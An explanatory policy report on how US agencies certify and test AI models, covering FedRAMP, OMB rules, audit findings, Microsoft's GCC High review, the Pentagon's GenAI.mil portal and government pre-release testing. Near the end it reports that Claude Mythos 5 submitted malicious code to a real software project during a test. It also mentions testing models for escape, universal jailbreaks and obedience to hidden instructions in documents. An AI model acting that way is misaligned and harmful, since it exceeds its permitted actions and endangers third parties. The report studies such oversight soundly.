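The next model will probably arrive the same way. On its help page, OpenAI describes the government service's main models as "all 'flagship' GPT models" from its commercial API, without listing names or versions. It warns that some models may reach the government version at a different time. In September 2026, GSA announced a 50 percent discount on pay-as-you-go use of ChatGPT models, including those in FedRAMP environments, with no minimum spend. The deal includes GSA's AI terms, which GSA presented as a way to safeguard government data.

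### The agency's duty to test

OMB's 2025 memorandum on federal AI use, M-25-21, covers some of what FedRAMP leaves out. It requires testing and an impact assessment for high-impact uses, and the agency must keep monitoring the use after deployment. These requirements depend on the task, so they apply whether or not the service is certified. Unlike FedRAMP's rules, they require someone to check whether the model gets payslips right.

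OMB wants agencies to test a model before deploying it, but FedRAMP lets the provider switch models and give notice afterward. If the benefits agency tested GPT-5.5 in May and its caseworkers were using GPT-5.6 in July, its test results would not cover the model in use. The agency can avoid this by specifying the model through the API or by signing a contract that requires early notice of a switch. Otherwise it has to notice the change and quickly run its old applications through the new model. GSA's USAi platform, where federal staff can try models from several developers, might help with a first comparison.

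Many uses also fall outside OMB's strictest requirements. HHS gave all its staff access to the new models, and most employees are presumably using them to draft emails or summarize documents, which isn't high-impact. But an employee who starts by summarizing case files may go on to ask which claims look doubtful. If colleagues come to rely on the answers, the office has a high-impact use that nobody has tested, and neither the provider nor FedRAMP could detect it from the outside.

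A chief AI officer might also be tempted to use OMB's waiver for critical operations when a model changes. If the provider retires the old model at the end of the month and the agency hasn't finished testing the new one, the agency has to either use an untested model or stop processing claims. Officials could honestly conclude that stopping would do more harm, but the emergency would result from the provider's release schedule and the agency's failure to prepare for it.

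### Should FedRAMP test models?

FedRAMP's defenders can reply that it was built to assess security and has never claimed to do more. The draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), its first scheme to give AI services priority, said that the FedRAMP process "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality" of a service. Agencies were to evaluate that themselves and consult their chief AI officers about generative AI. Similarly, the presumption of adequacy in the U.S. Code doesn't relieve an agency of its own information security duties. In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP complained that "far too many people" had taken its authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the government. It also warned officials, at least indirectly, about model changes. Under its *Significant Change Notifications* (2026) rules for the 20x pilot, anyone who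 authorizes a service should account for the risk that the provider will change it.

This reply seems right about accuracy. A firm that checks cloud security has no special knowledge of housing law, and a central test of whether a model "works" would be of little use to an agency with an unusual task. If FedRAMP had to approve every new model, it would also bring back the queue it has just spent two years clearing, and agencies would be stuck with older models that may well be worse.

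The reply is less convincing for behavior that is much the same in every agency. Whether a model obeys hidden instructions in a document doesn't depend much on whether the document is about housing or farm subsidies. If forty agencies each have to test for this, they repeat one another's work, which is the problem OMB created FedRAMP to solve. The smaller agencies probably won't test at all. In the 2024 draft, FedRAMP said it might ask for performance metrics or responsible-use policies, though the final version dropped the planned benchmarks.

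A test with hidden instructions would also stay within FedRAMP's security role, because FedRAMP's own scope rule covers leaks of federal data. A new model may be more or less prone to such leaks than the old one. A provider that adds the new model as an adaptive change already has to verify afterwards that the service still works and is securely configured. FedRAMP could require the test as part of that check without judging whether the model understands the rules on shared tenancies.

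## What have audits of reused security reviews found?

The benefits agency can safely rely on an existing review of its cloud service if the reviewers did good work and the agency's own official reads what they found. Auditors have repeatedly found officials who didn't read the file or couldn't show that they had. There is less evidence on the quality of the original reviews, and the most detailed account comes from journalists who investigated one Microsoft product.

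### Do officials read the file?

The Defense Department's internal watchdog, the office of inspector general (OIG), reviewed five military systems for its *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023): two from the Air Force and one each from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. The systems ran on three commercial cloud services, all of which had the required FedRAMP and Pentagon approvals. The auditors examined whether the official who signed each system's ATO had read the documents behind those approvals and the later monitoring reports.

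None of the five officials had read everything the rules required. They only had to read the test results and consider what they meant for their own systems, without repeating any tests. All five believed the earlier approvals had dealt with the risk. The Army official didn't know about the requirement, and the Marine Corps official never asked for the documents. The Navy official and one Air Force official relied on scans of their own systems, which couldn't reveal weaknesses in the cloud service underneath. The other Air Force official reported reviewing the risks before first signing, but had no record of it and didn't look at the later reports.

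The unread files listed flaws that the providers hadn't yet fixed, including some that could let an attacker bypass sign-in or change a system's settings. An official who knew about them could have added protections or written stricter contract terms. Nextgov's *Pentagon didn't check risks before authorizing cloud services, watchdog finds* (2023) describes the public version of the audit as partially redacted, so it is hard to judge how serious the flaws were.

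Five systems is a small sample, and because the auditors didn't choose them at random, the odds for a random sample don't strictly apply. Still, the inspector general reasonably suspected that the problem was systemic. If half of all such officials read their files, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that none of five chosen at random had done so.

The Army agreed to have its official review the file by the end of April 2023. The Navy Department agreed to improve its reviews for the Navy and Marine Corps systems but saw no need to re-evaluate the Navy's ATO separately. The Air Force promised better guidance without saying whether it would re-evaluate its two ATOs.

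Civilian agencies did better in the Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2026), though the test was different. The office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies: the State Department, the Transportation Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. The agencies could show that they had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for six of the eight systems. For one of the other two, State Department officials said that they had no monthly monitoring meetings with the provider and that a reorganization had moved the responsible teams.

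Only three of the eight systems met all of GAO's monitoring criteria, which also covered activity logs and tools for finding vulnerabilities. VA, for example, had read its providers' reports but had no evidence that it collected or reviewed the logs. Most of the agencies believed they were monitoring their systems properly.

GAO counted missing evidence as a failure, so some agencies it marked as failing may have done the work without keeping proof. The Transportation Department got GAO to withdraw one finding by producing documents it hadn't supplied earlier. But missing records are still a problem when reviews are reused, because the next official has no account of the earlier work to read.

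The Energy Department's inspector general found a similar problem in a 2023 audit, *Security over Cloud Computing Technologies at Select Department of Energy Locations*. The auditors reported weaknesses in how the department tracked its cloud systems. According to the news site MeriTalk, some of these systems could have exposed a site to risks that the authorizing official didn't know about and hadn't explicitly accepted.

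### Gaps in the agencies' own files

An agency that builds a system on an approved cloud service still has to test and document the parts it controls. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) examined the files for ten such systems at four agencies, checking 24 of the 97 security controls that FedRAMP treated as core. The agencies had fully summarized their test results for only three of the ten systems. GSA left out the results for 17 controls on one of its systems.

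For half of the systems, the agency had no letter authorizing the cloud service, and only three letters had reached FedRAMP. FedRAMP uses these letters to know which agencies to warn when a service is breached or loses its approval, so if the benefits agency forgot to send its letter, it might be among the last to hear.

GAO also surveyed 24 large agencies, and 15 of them reported using a total of 247 cloud services that FedRAMP hadn't authorized. An official at one agency said FedRAMP's process took so long that the agency had to issue its own authorization in the meantime. This is a good argument for a faster route, since a slow central review can push agencies to use services before that review is finished.

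The problem had shrunk by the time of GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), but nine agencies still reported using unauthorized services even though the number of FedRAMP authorizations had risen by about 60 percent since 2019. GAO also surveyed six agencies and 13 providers. Their estimates of the cost of an authorization ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, and some providers complained that third-party assessors were inconsistent.

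Agencies were fairly content with FedRAMP in the 2019 survey. Eleven thought it had made their data more secure, ten saw no change, and one thought its data had become less secure because it had lost control and insight. Of 23 agencies that answered a question about third-party assessments, 22 found them useful, partly because they could spend less time on their own reviews. Saving that time is a real benefit if the assessments are sound, but the survey can't establish that they are, since an official who never reads an assessment is unlikely to notice its flaws.

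An audit of the assessors would help settle this. GSA's inspector general once planned a similar review, of how FedRAMP authorizes and accredits third-party providers, but ended up examining the program office's goals instead, according to GSA OIG's *Audit of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2019). FedScoop's *FedRAMP office lacks mission clarity, watchdog says* reported that the auditors concluded the office had no clear mission and so couldn't adequately measure its effectiveness.

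### Which recommendations remain open?

GAO also audited cloud security practices at four other agencies in May 2023 and cloud purchasing guidance at 24 agencies in September 2024. Its 2026 report gives the status of both.

| Audit | Recommendations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GSA OIG, March 2019 | 3 | GSA has acted on all of them |
| GAO, December 2019 | 25 | At least 23 closed as implemented by November 2025 |
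| DoD OIG, February 2023 | 6 | 1 open in February 2026: the Air Force's re-evaluation of its two ATOs |
| GAO, May 2023 | 35 | 9 not fully implemented in April 2026 |
| GAO, January 2024 | 3 | All closed as implemented |
| GAO, September 2024 | 17 | 12 not fully implemented in April 2026 |
| GAO, June 2026 | 12 | All open in August 2026 |

The Air Force item is the most telling because it was still open three years after the audit, even though it only requires two officials to read some documents and reconsider their decisions.

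A closed recommendation doesn't necessarily mean the problem has gone away. In 2019, GAO told GSA to automate more of the monitoring of cloud services. GAO closed that item in fiscal year 2025 because GSA had started a pilot. The pilot is progress, but it gives little evidence about whether officials read what the automated systems produce. GAO also told OMB to hold agencies to the FedRAMP requirement, and OMB's main response, M-24-15, came more than four years later.

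### Failures that leave no record

The Pentagon's auditors and GAO warned of greater risk, but they didn't trace any particular breach to a flaw described in an unread report. Such breaches may be rare, or auditors may not know about them because an intruder can copy data without being noticed.

For *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security* (2026), a working group of the federal inspectors general's council (CIGIE) drew on 35 audit reports from 2014 to 2024. Thirteen described problems with assessment and authorization, and ten with continuous monitoring. The group was collecting lessons from reported problems and didn't check whether agencies had since fixed them, so these figures aren't failure rates.

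The audits also didn't compare what one agency missed when it reused an assessment with what another missed when it assessed the same service afresh. The auditors found officials skipping the step that makes reuse safe, but officials who had to do the whole assessment themselves might have skipped even more. GAO also excluded agencies it had recently audited when it chose four agencies for 2026. This spreads its audits across more agencies but makes it hard to tell whether any one agency is improving.

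All these audits examined the security of cloud services, not AI models, but officials probably have similar habits when they approve models. Officials who don't open a security report that the rules require them to read seem unlikely to look for a model's test results.

### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. It includes the email service Exchange Online and the meeting and chat service Teams. In March 2026, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of how GCC High got FedRAMP authorization. The investigation drew on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

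The Justice Department was the first to approve GCC High. A third-party assessor hired by Microsoft evaluated the product, and then the department did its own evaluation. In early 2020, its deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, authorized GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. The approval put GCC High on the FedRAMP Marketplace as "in process". Other agencies could use it while FedRAMP reviewed it, and many did. Defense contractors bought it too, because Microsoft marketed it as meeting FedRAMP's requirements.

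FedRAMP's review began in April 2020 and soon stalled over data-flow diagrams, which show how data travels from server to server and where software encrypts and decrypts it. Without them, the reviewers couldn't tell whether a message was protected along its whole route. When Microsoft objected that diagrams for every part of GCC High would be too hard to produce, the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online. Some months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where the encryption happened. One former reviewer told ProPublica that they "never got past Exchange."

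Microsoft's main contact with the government, John Bergin, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the drawings. That complaint is fair, but FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template, and members of the review team recalled that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. Bergin conceded that Microsoft was "maybe incompetent" at drawing them, and the company says it shared the information in other ways.

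The assessors also had doubts, according to a former FedRAMP reviewer. Microsoft had hired Coalfire and later replaced it with another firm, Kratos. The reviewer said that in 2020 both firms privately told FedRAMP it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to raise such concerns confidentially if they were unwilling to put them in their official reports. Kratos officially recommended GCC High, stands by that recommendation, and denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully examine. Coalfire didn't answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft says it knows of no private warnings. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should have pushed Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more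 training.

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had already authorized, and stole emails from senior officials. After a call with the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, believed the White House would support a firm stance. That October, Conrad ended the GCC High review after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

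Microsoft turned to the Justice Department for support. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should simply accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sided with Microsoft. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and the GCC High decisions. In a statement Microsoft provided, Rogers stood by the department's evaluation and said FedRAMP had improperly dismissed it.

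Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and asked for other evidence. The team finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft looked for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" but also noted that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product. On December 26, 2024, FedRAMP authorized GCC High with conditions and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report.

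Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation throughout and fixed problems "where possible". It also says that it never received the 2024 team's feedback and that it has met the conditions of the authorization. GSA didn't answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP had made "significant reforms to strengthen governance" since the product arrived in 2020.

The reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure. The investigation doesn't establish that it was insecure, or that anyone broke into it. By the end of 2024, a conditional approval with a warning may have been the best choice left, since the Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centers. The more serious mistake was letting agencies deploy the product for almost five years while the basic questions went unanswered.

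The reviews also missed Microsoft's use of engineers based in China to service its government systems, including GCC High. Justice Department officials learned of this in 2025 from ProPublica's reporting. The department doesn't allow foreign citizens to do such work without a waiver. Microsoft's written security plan didn't mention the engineers, though the company says it told department officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice.

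### Would 20x prevent another GCC High?

It is harder for FedRAMP to reject a service that is already widely used. FedRAMP 20x does the most to solve this problem, because FedRAMP can now decide before any agency has committed to the service.

The problem could recur. Agencies are already using services that have pilot certifications but must still pass an independent assessment under the new rules. If ChatGPT failed its assessment in 2027, after dozens of agencies had built their work around it, FedRAMP would face a choice much like the one it faced with GCC High. Low prices could also help products spread. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) warns that there is "no such thing as a free lunch", comparing the government's recent deals for cheap AI tools with the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered government customers in the early 2020s.

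Assessors still have a conflict of interest because the provider usually chooses and pays them. An assessor may lose the client by writing a damaging report, while the most it risks by writing a soft one is its accreditation. GSA told ProPublica that the system creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should state problems in a formal finding. A formal finding would be better than a private warning because agencies could read it. But if FedRAMP discourages private warnings and providers still pay assessors, it may hear about fewer problems. Class A doesn't require a FedRAMP-recognized assessor.

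Honest assessors can also be deceived. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. Prosecutors allege that the employee misled agencies about a cloud platform's security and its compliance with FedRAMP's standards, hid its deficiencies from the assessors, and told others to conceal the true state of the system during demonstrations. The former employee had pleaded not guilty when ProPublica reported on the case in March 2026. Prosecutors haven't charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government. The automated checks in 20x might make this kind of deception harder, because faking a result every night takes more work than staging one demonstration, but a dishonest employee could still rig the checks.

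Reviewers could become even more likely to trust the review before theirs. Under 20x, FedRAMP no longer has to argue with a sponsoring department that has already staked its reputation on the product, but 20x doesn't replace the sponsor's review. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. M-24-15 instead calls for an expert program that can analyze and validate what providers claim. The benefits agency has to presume that the assessment behind a certification is adequate, while FedRAMP expects the agency to judge the risk. Both could easily fail to examine the product's security closely.

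FedRAMP is responding by making the evidence easier to read and telling agencies to read it. Its draft rules of May 2026 say that agencies "should" name a senior security official to review each provider's reports and attend the quarterly meetings. They also say that agencies should look at the files of other cloud services that a certified service depends on. Clearer reports might have helped the Navy official, who was at least looking at scans, but they would not have helped the Marine Corps official, who never asked for the file.

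Cuts have also left FedRAMP with few people to take that hard look. ProPublica reported that its staff is down to about two dozen and that its annual budget of $10 million is the lowest in a decade. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, targeted the program early on. GSA's inspector general reported that the agency as a whole made widespread staff cuts before it had effective plans for reorganizing (GSA OIG, 2025).

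FedRAMP spent 480 hours on GCC High before Conrad ended the review, and that wasn't enough. Spending the same time on each of the 131 services it authorized under Rev5 in fiscal year 2025 would have taken, by a rough calculation, more than 30 people working full time. Most products are simpler than GCC High and need much less time, but a program this small can handle very few difficult cases.

Automation helps with routine work, but it would have helped less with GCC High, where someone had to read Microsoft's paper on encryption and notice that Microsoft hadn't answered the question. People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the program is now little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA says its oversight has become stronger. In 2020, a shortage of reviewers would have lengthened the queue, and companies and agencies would have complained. Now that FedRAMP aims to decide within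 30 days, a shortage is more likely to make reviews shallower, which outsiders would find much harder to notice.

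## Can the Pentagon field new models within 30 days?

The Pentagon wants its staff to have the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. GenAI.mil, its main portal for AI tools, missed that target with GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, 2026, making the deadline August 8, but the portal still offered an older version on August 31. Civilian agencies had been able to use GPT-5.6 since July 10.

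The difference probably comes from where the model runs. OpenAI added GPT-5.6 to a service that civilian agencies were already using, but the Pentagon wanted a separate version for military data.

### What the military adds to FedRAMP

The military also reuses security reviews. DISA starts from a provider's FedRAMP file when it decides whether to grant a provisional authorization for a particular impact level. The level depends mainly on how sensitive the data is. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which isn't secret but needs specific safeguards. Level 5 is for more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret.

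At Level 2, the Pentagon generally accepts a Moderate FedRAMP approval as is. At Levels 4 and 5, the provider also has to meet extra defense requirements, and Level 5 requires separation from ordinary commercial customers. The Pentagon built these additions on FedRAMP's older list of controls, so it's unclear how much work a 20x certification would save a provider.

The models on GenAI.mil have Level 5 approval, the highest for unclassified data (DefenseScoop, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Navy guidance still forbids users to enter personally identifiable or health information (Military Times, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, 2026). A Navy clerk could ask a model to reconcile two lists of spare parts but not to summarize a sailor's medical file. The housing applications at the benefits agency would also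 be off limits.

A military service or defense agency still needs its own ATO for any system it builds on an approved cloud service. The inspector general's 2023 audit found officials signing such ATOs without reading the earlier reviews. A shared portal such as GenAI.mil avoids some of this work, because a clerk who logs in isn't building a system. A command that connected a model to its own maintenance database would presumably need an ATO for the resulting system.

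### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the 30-day target in a January 9, 2026 memorandum that laid out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He directed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs GenAI.mil, to arrange with vendors for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and wrote that this "shall be a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

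The criterion applies to vendors, but the government causes some of the delay. A company could hand over its model on release day and still miss the deadline because the military's testers hadn't finished. If buyers apply the criterion strictly, they may pressure the testers or prefer the product that needs the least checking.

Hegseth also wanted Pentagon components to accept each other's approvals more quickly, which the memo calls "rapid ATO reciprocity". This could save months, but approvals based on poor reviews would also spread through the department faster.

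The memo is less clear about testing. A passage headed "Wartime Approach to Blockers" begins "We must eliminate blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation", then lists certification, contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Hegseth clearly wants more data sharing, so "blockers to data sharing" must mean obstacles to it. By the same grammar, the Pentagon should remove obstacles to testing, perhaps by hiring more testers. But "other policies that inhibit" suggests that testing and certification are themselves among the obstacles.

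In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees weapons testing in realistic conditions, to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered. The office isn't known to have tested GenAI.mil's chatbots, but the order makes it harder to read the memo as a call for more testing.

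The memo also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board couldn't waive a test that Congress requires, but it could presumably waive one required only by the department's own instructions. Hegseth told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't specify whether "alignment" means how well a model follows human intentions or how well the department's offices agree with one another. Either way, Hegseth ranked the two risks before anyone had tested the particular model.

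In June 2026, a national security memorandum added an instruction to onboard several AI vendors faster. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has argued for having more than one vendor. He called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", because that model might have fallen behind, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

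### How long each product took

GenAI.mil opened a month before Hegseth signed the strategy. The department has since added two products to the first:

| Product | Announced for GenAI.mil | Available | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | December 2025 | December 9, 2025 | Little or none in public |
| xAI's Grok | December 2025 | August 31, 2026 | More than eight months |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 203 days |

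Gemini's short wait is little evidence of how fast approval was, because Google and the Pentagon had prepared before they announced anything. Grok's arrival confused even reporters. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described it as already on the portal. But on the day ChatGPT arrived, Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not yet announced any formal deployment of Grok. The department announced one later that day.

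ChatGPT reached the portal later than OpenAI had estimated. In mid-June, the company expected it to arrive in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived about eight weeks after that. Coverage of the launch mentions months of security testing but doesn't explain the delay.

Meanwhile, the Navy Department had ordered its organizations to move to GenAI.mil by April 30. Gemini was the only model officially available to them there for the next four months, so they depended on a single vendor for everyday unclassified work, the kind of dependence Michael warned about.

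These waits are for new products, and the 30-day target may be meant mainly for new versions of products already in use. It also may not formally bind these vendors, because Hegseth made it a criterion for future purchases. The Pentagon had already awarded $200 million contracts to OpenAI, xAI and Google in 2025, according to an article posted by the JTNC, a military networking center.

### What the months of testing covered

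The fullest public description of the testing comes from a former defense official who took part in such tests and spoke anonymously to Nextgov/FCW. The official called the preparation "arduous". Staff have to find enough computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it. DISA builds this environment while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could get out.

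The NSA's search for ways the model could escape goes beyond what FedRAMP's rules spell out, because it examines what the model might do. The test also seems well chosen, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a testing environment. But one former official's account isn't enough to establish how hard the NSA tried, which version it tested or what result would have kept ChatGPT off the portal.

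Part of those months also went into building the environment rather than testing the model. OpenAI and the Pentagon began work in February on a version of ChatGPT separate from the commercial one. Nobody has published how the time was divided. The split matters for the 30-day target because the environment only has to be built once, while each new model may need testing.

The former official's account doesn't mention accuracy. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out that Level 5 approval doesn't cover it either. According to the article posted by the JTNC, the department's February press release about ChatGPT didn't mention the risk of factual errors. The Pentagon may have tested for them privately. If it didn't, a logistics officer who asks ChatGPT to reconcile supply records has to test its accuracy on that task, just as the benefits agency does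 with its applications.

### Do later versions arrive faster?

The Pentagon should be able to field new models within 30 days, since the servers, user accounts and security rules are already in place. But there is little public evidence so far, and it is not very encouraging.

On August 31, ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, offered GPT-5.4 Terra. That model was probably at least four months old by then, because OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.5 to civilian agencies in April. So the portal launched with the kind of model Hegseth had complained about. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon", but that model is less capable than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

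It isn't clear why the portal opened with the older version. The testers may have started on GPT-5.4 in the spring and not wanted to start again, which would be sensible but would leave every new product out of date on its first day. Or OpenAI may not have finished adapting GPT-5.6 to the military environment. The dates of Gemini's updates would be a better test because it has been on the portal longest, but coverage of GenAI.mil includes the dates products arrived, not the dates their versions changed.

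The military's switch to other models on its classified systems offers a rough comparison. Around the end of February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered staff to remove its models. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms barring their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It is fighting the designation in court. By September 10, more than six months later, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. Work on Maven, a system that helps analysts find objects in imagery, had moved months earlier.

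The migration suggests that pressure from senior leaders can't reduce every change to 30 days. It doesn't show that a model update needs six months, because replacing a vendor is harder than updating a model. An update might take 30 days if DISA and the NSA received the model before its public release and examined only what had changed. Given this record, 30 days looks unrealistic for a vendor starting from nothing.

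### The military case for speed

The Pentagon's best example of a benefit comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. The department told Congress in May 2026 that nine writers finished in six weeks. The work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. This is the department's own account, without an independent judgment of the order's quality. But even if the true saving were half as large, officers would have months for other work. Demand also seems real, since the portal had 1.7 million unique users after nine months, although that figure doesn't show how often they came back.

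The corps did this work before ChatGPT or Grok were officially available, so the example is a good argument for giving staff a capable model but a weaker one for replacing that model within 30 days of each release.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil, which offered no API access and didn't let the official build agents or use the tool inside an email inbox. A newer model in the same chat window wouldn't add these features. The comparison still suggests that delay creates a security risk, because people who have a much better tool at home may be tempted to use it for government work.

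The argument for having the newest model is stronger when an opponent has it too. A military that defends its networks with a months-old model could lose to an attacker using the latest one, and in combat a delay of a few weeks might lead to deaths. GenAI.mil isn't meant for that work. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they don't want its models used for combat, and the department is developing other tools for classified networks.

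On the portal, the benefit of the latest model is modest, but so is the harm from most mistakes. If ChatGPT fills out a travel form wrongly, somebody can correct it. A light review of each update is easier to defend there than in the strategy's project on AI agents for battle management, which extends "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Mistakes in that project could kill people, but the 30-day passage makes no exception for it.

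### The office overseeing responsible AI

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI." The CDAO sets the policy, and its Responsible AI Division has the job of building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring so that components will adopt AI sooner. Components do most of the practical work, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026.

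The division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reported that CDAO officials told GAO the division was unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. The department had moved the CDAO under its research and engineering chief in August 2025. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, saw this change as an opportunity "to move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

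GAO also found that the council meant to coordinate responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four components thought the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, so GAO warned that it could lapse again. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished.

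Three people couldn't examine every new model for each of the department's AI uses, so the components would have to do most of that work. The department had counted 378 uses by February, and CDAO officials thought the true number was higher. GAO surveyed ten components about one use each, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four said their offices hadn't identified the operational risks. The Air Force complained in its response that vendors revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms.

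Ten cases can't represent the whole department. The survey also ended in August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and before Hegseth set the 30-day target, so the department already had these gaps when the strategy called for faster deployment.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email, but in late October GAO still listed them as open and had set no completion date.

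## What do government tests before release add?

FedRAMP doesn't test how a new model behaves, and the benefits agency has few people who could. Two government bodies test frontier models, often before release: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Their tests can lead a developer to fix a weakness before the public gets the model. But the agency can rarely use these tests as evidence for its own decision, because it sees little of what the testers did or found.

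### What the two institutes test

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first in 2024, when the office was called the AI Safety Institute, and have since updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

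The tests focus on national security risks, including whether a model could help someone attack a computer network. Developers often give CAISI a version with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that testers can find out whether a model that would normally refuse to write attack code is able to write it. But agencies use the version with safeguards, so someone also has to test how well the safeguards work.

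CAISI can bring in experts from other agencies, work in classified settings and keep testing after release. NIST's announcement doesn't specify how long a developer has to make a model available or mention any duty to wait for the results. CAISI has published some of its work, such as an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the administration reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on its assessments.

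The British institute has tested a wider range of behavior, at least on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is a technical report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. It lists the institute's tests of the model's hacking skill, the strength of its safeguards, its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) and how well people can monitor its reasoning.

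The institute sometimes had little time to test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the institute's work on the safeguards as "a brief initial testing window". Even so, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic had also offered outsiders rewards for finding one, but they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The skill of the testers may therefore matter more than the number of hours.

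The institute publishes some results itself, including those from attacks on simulated company networks, and developers summarize others. About eight of the more than 300 pages in Anthropic's system card cover the institute's work.

The institute's access to models also depends on the developer. Anthropic kept a later model, Mythos 5.1, out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. During one of the institute's earlier tests, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests. That may be why the institute didn't get Mythos 5.1, but eWeek did not establish the reason.

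### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Its third section gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

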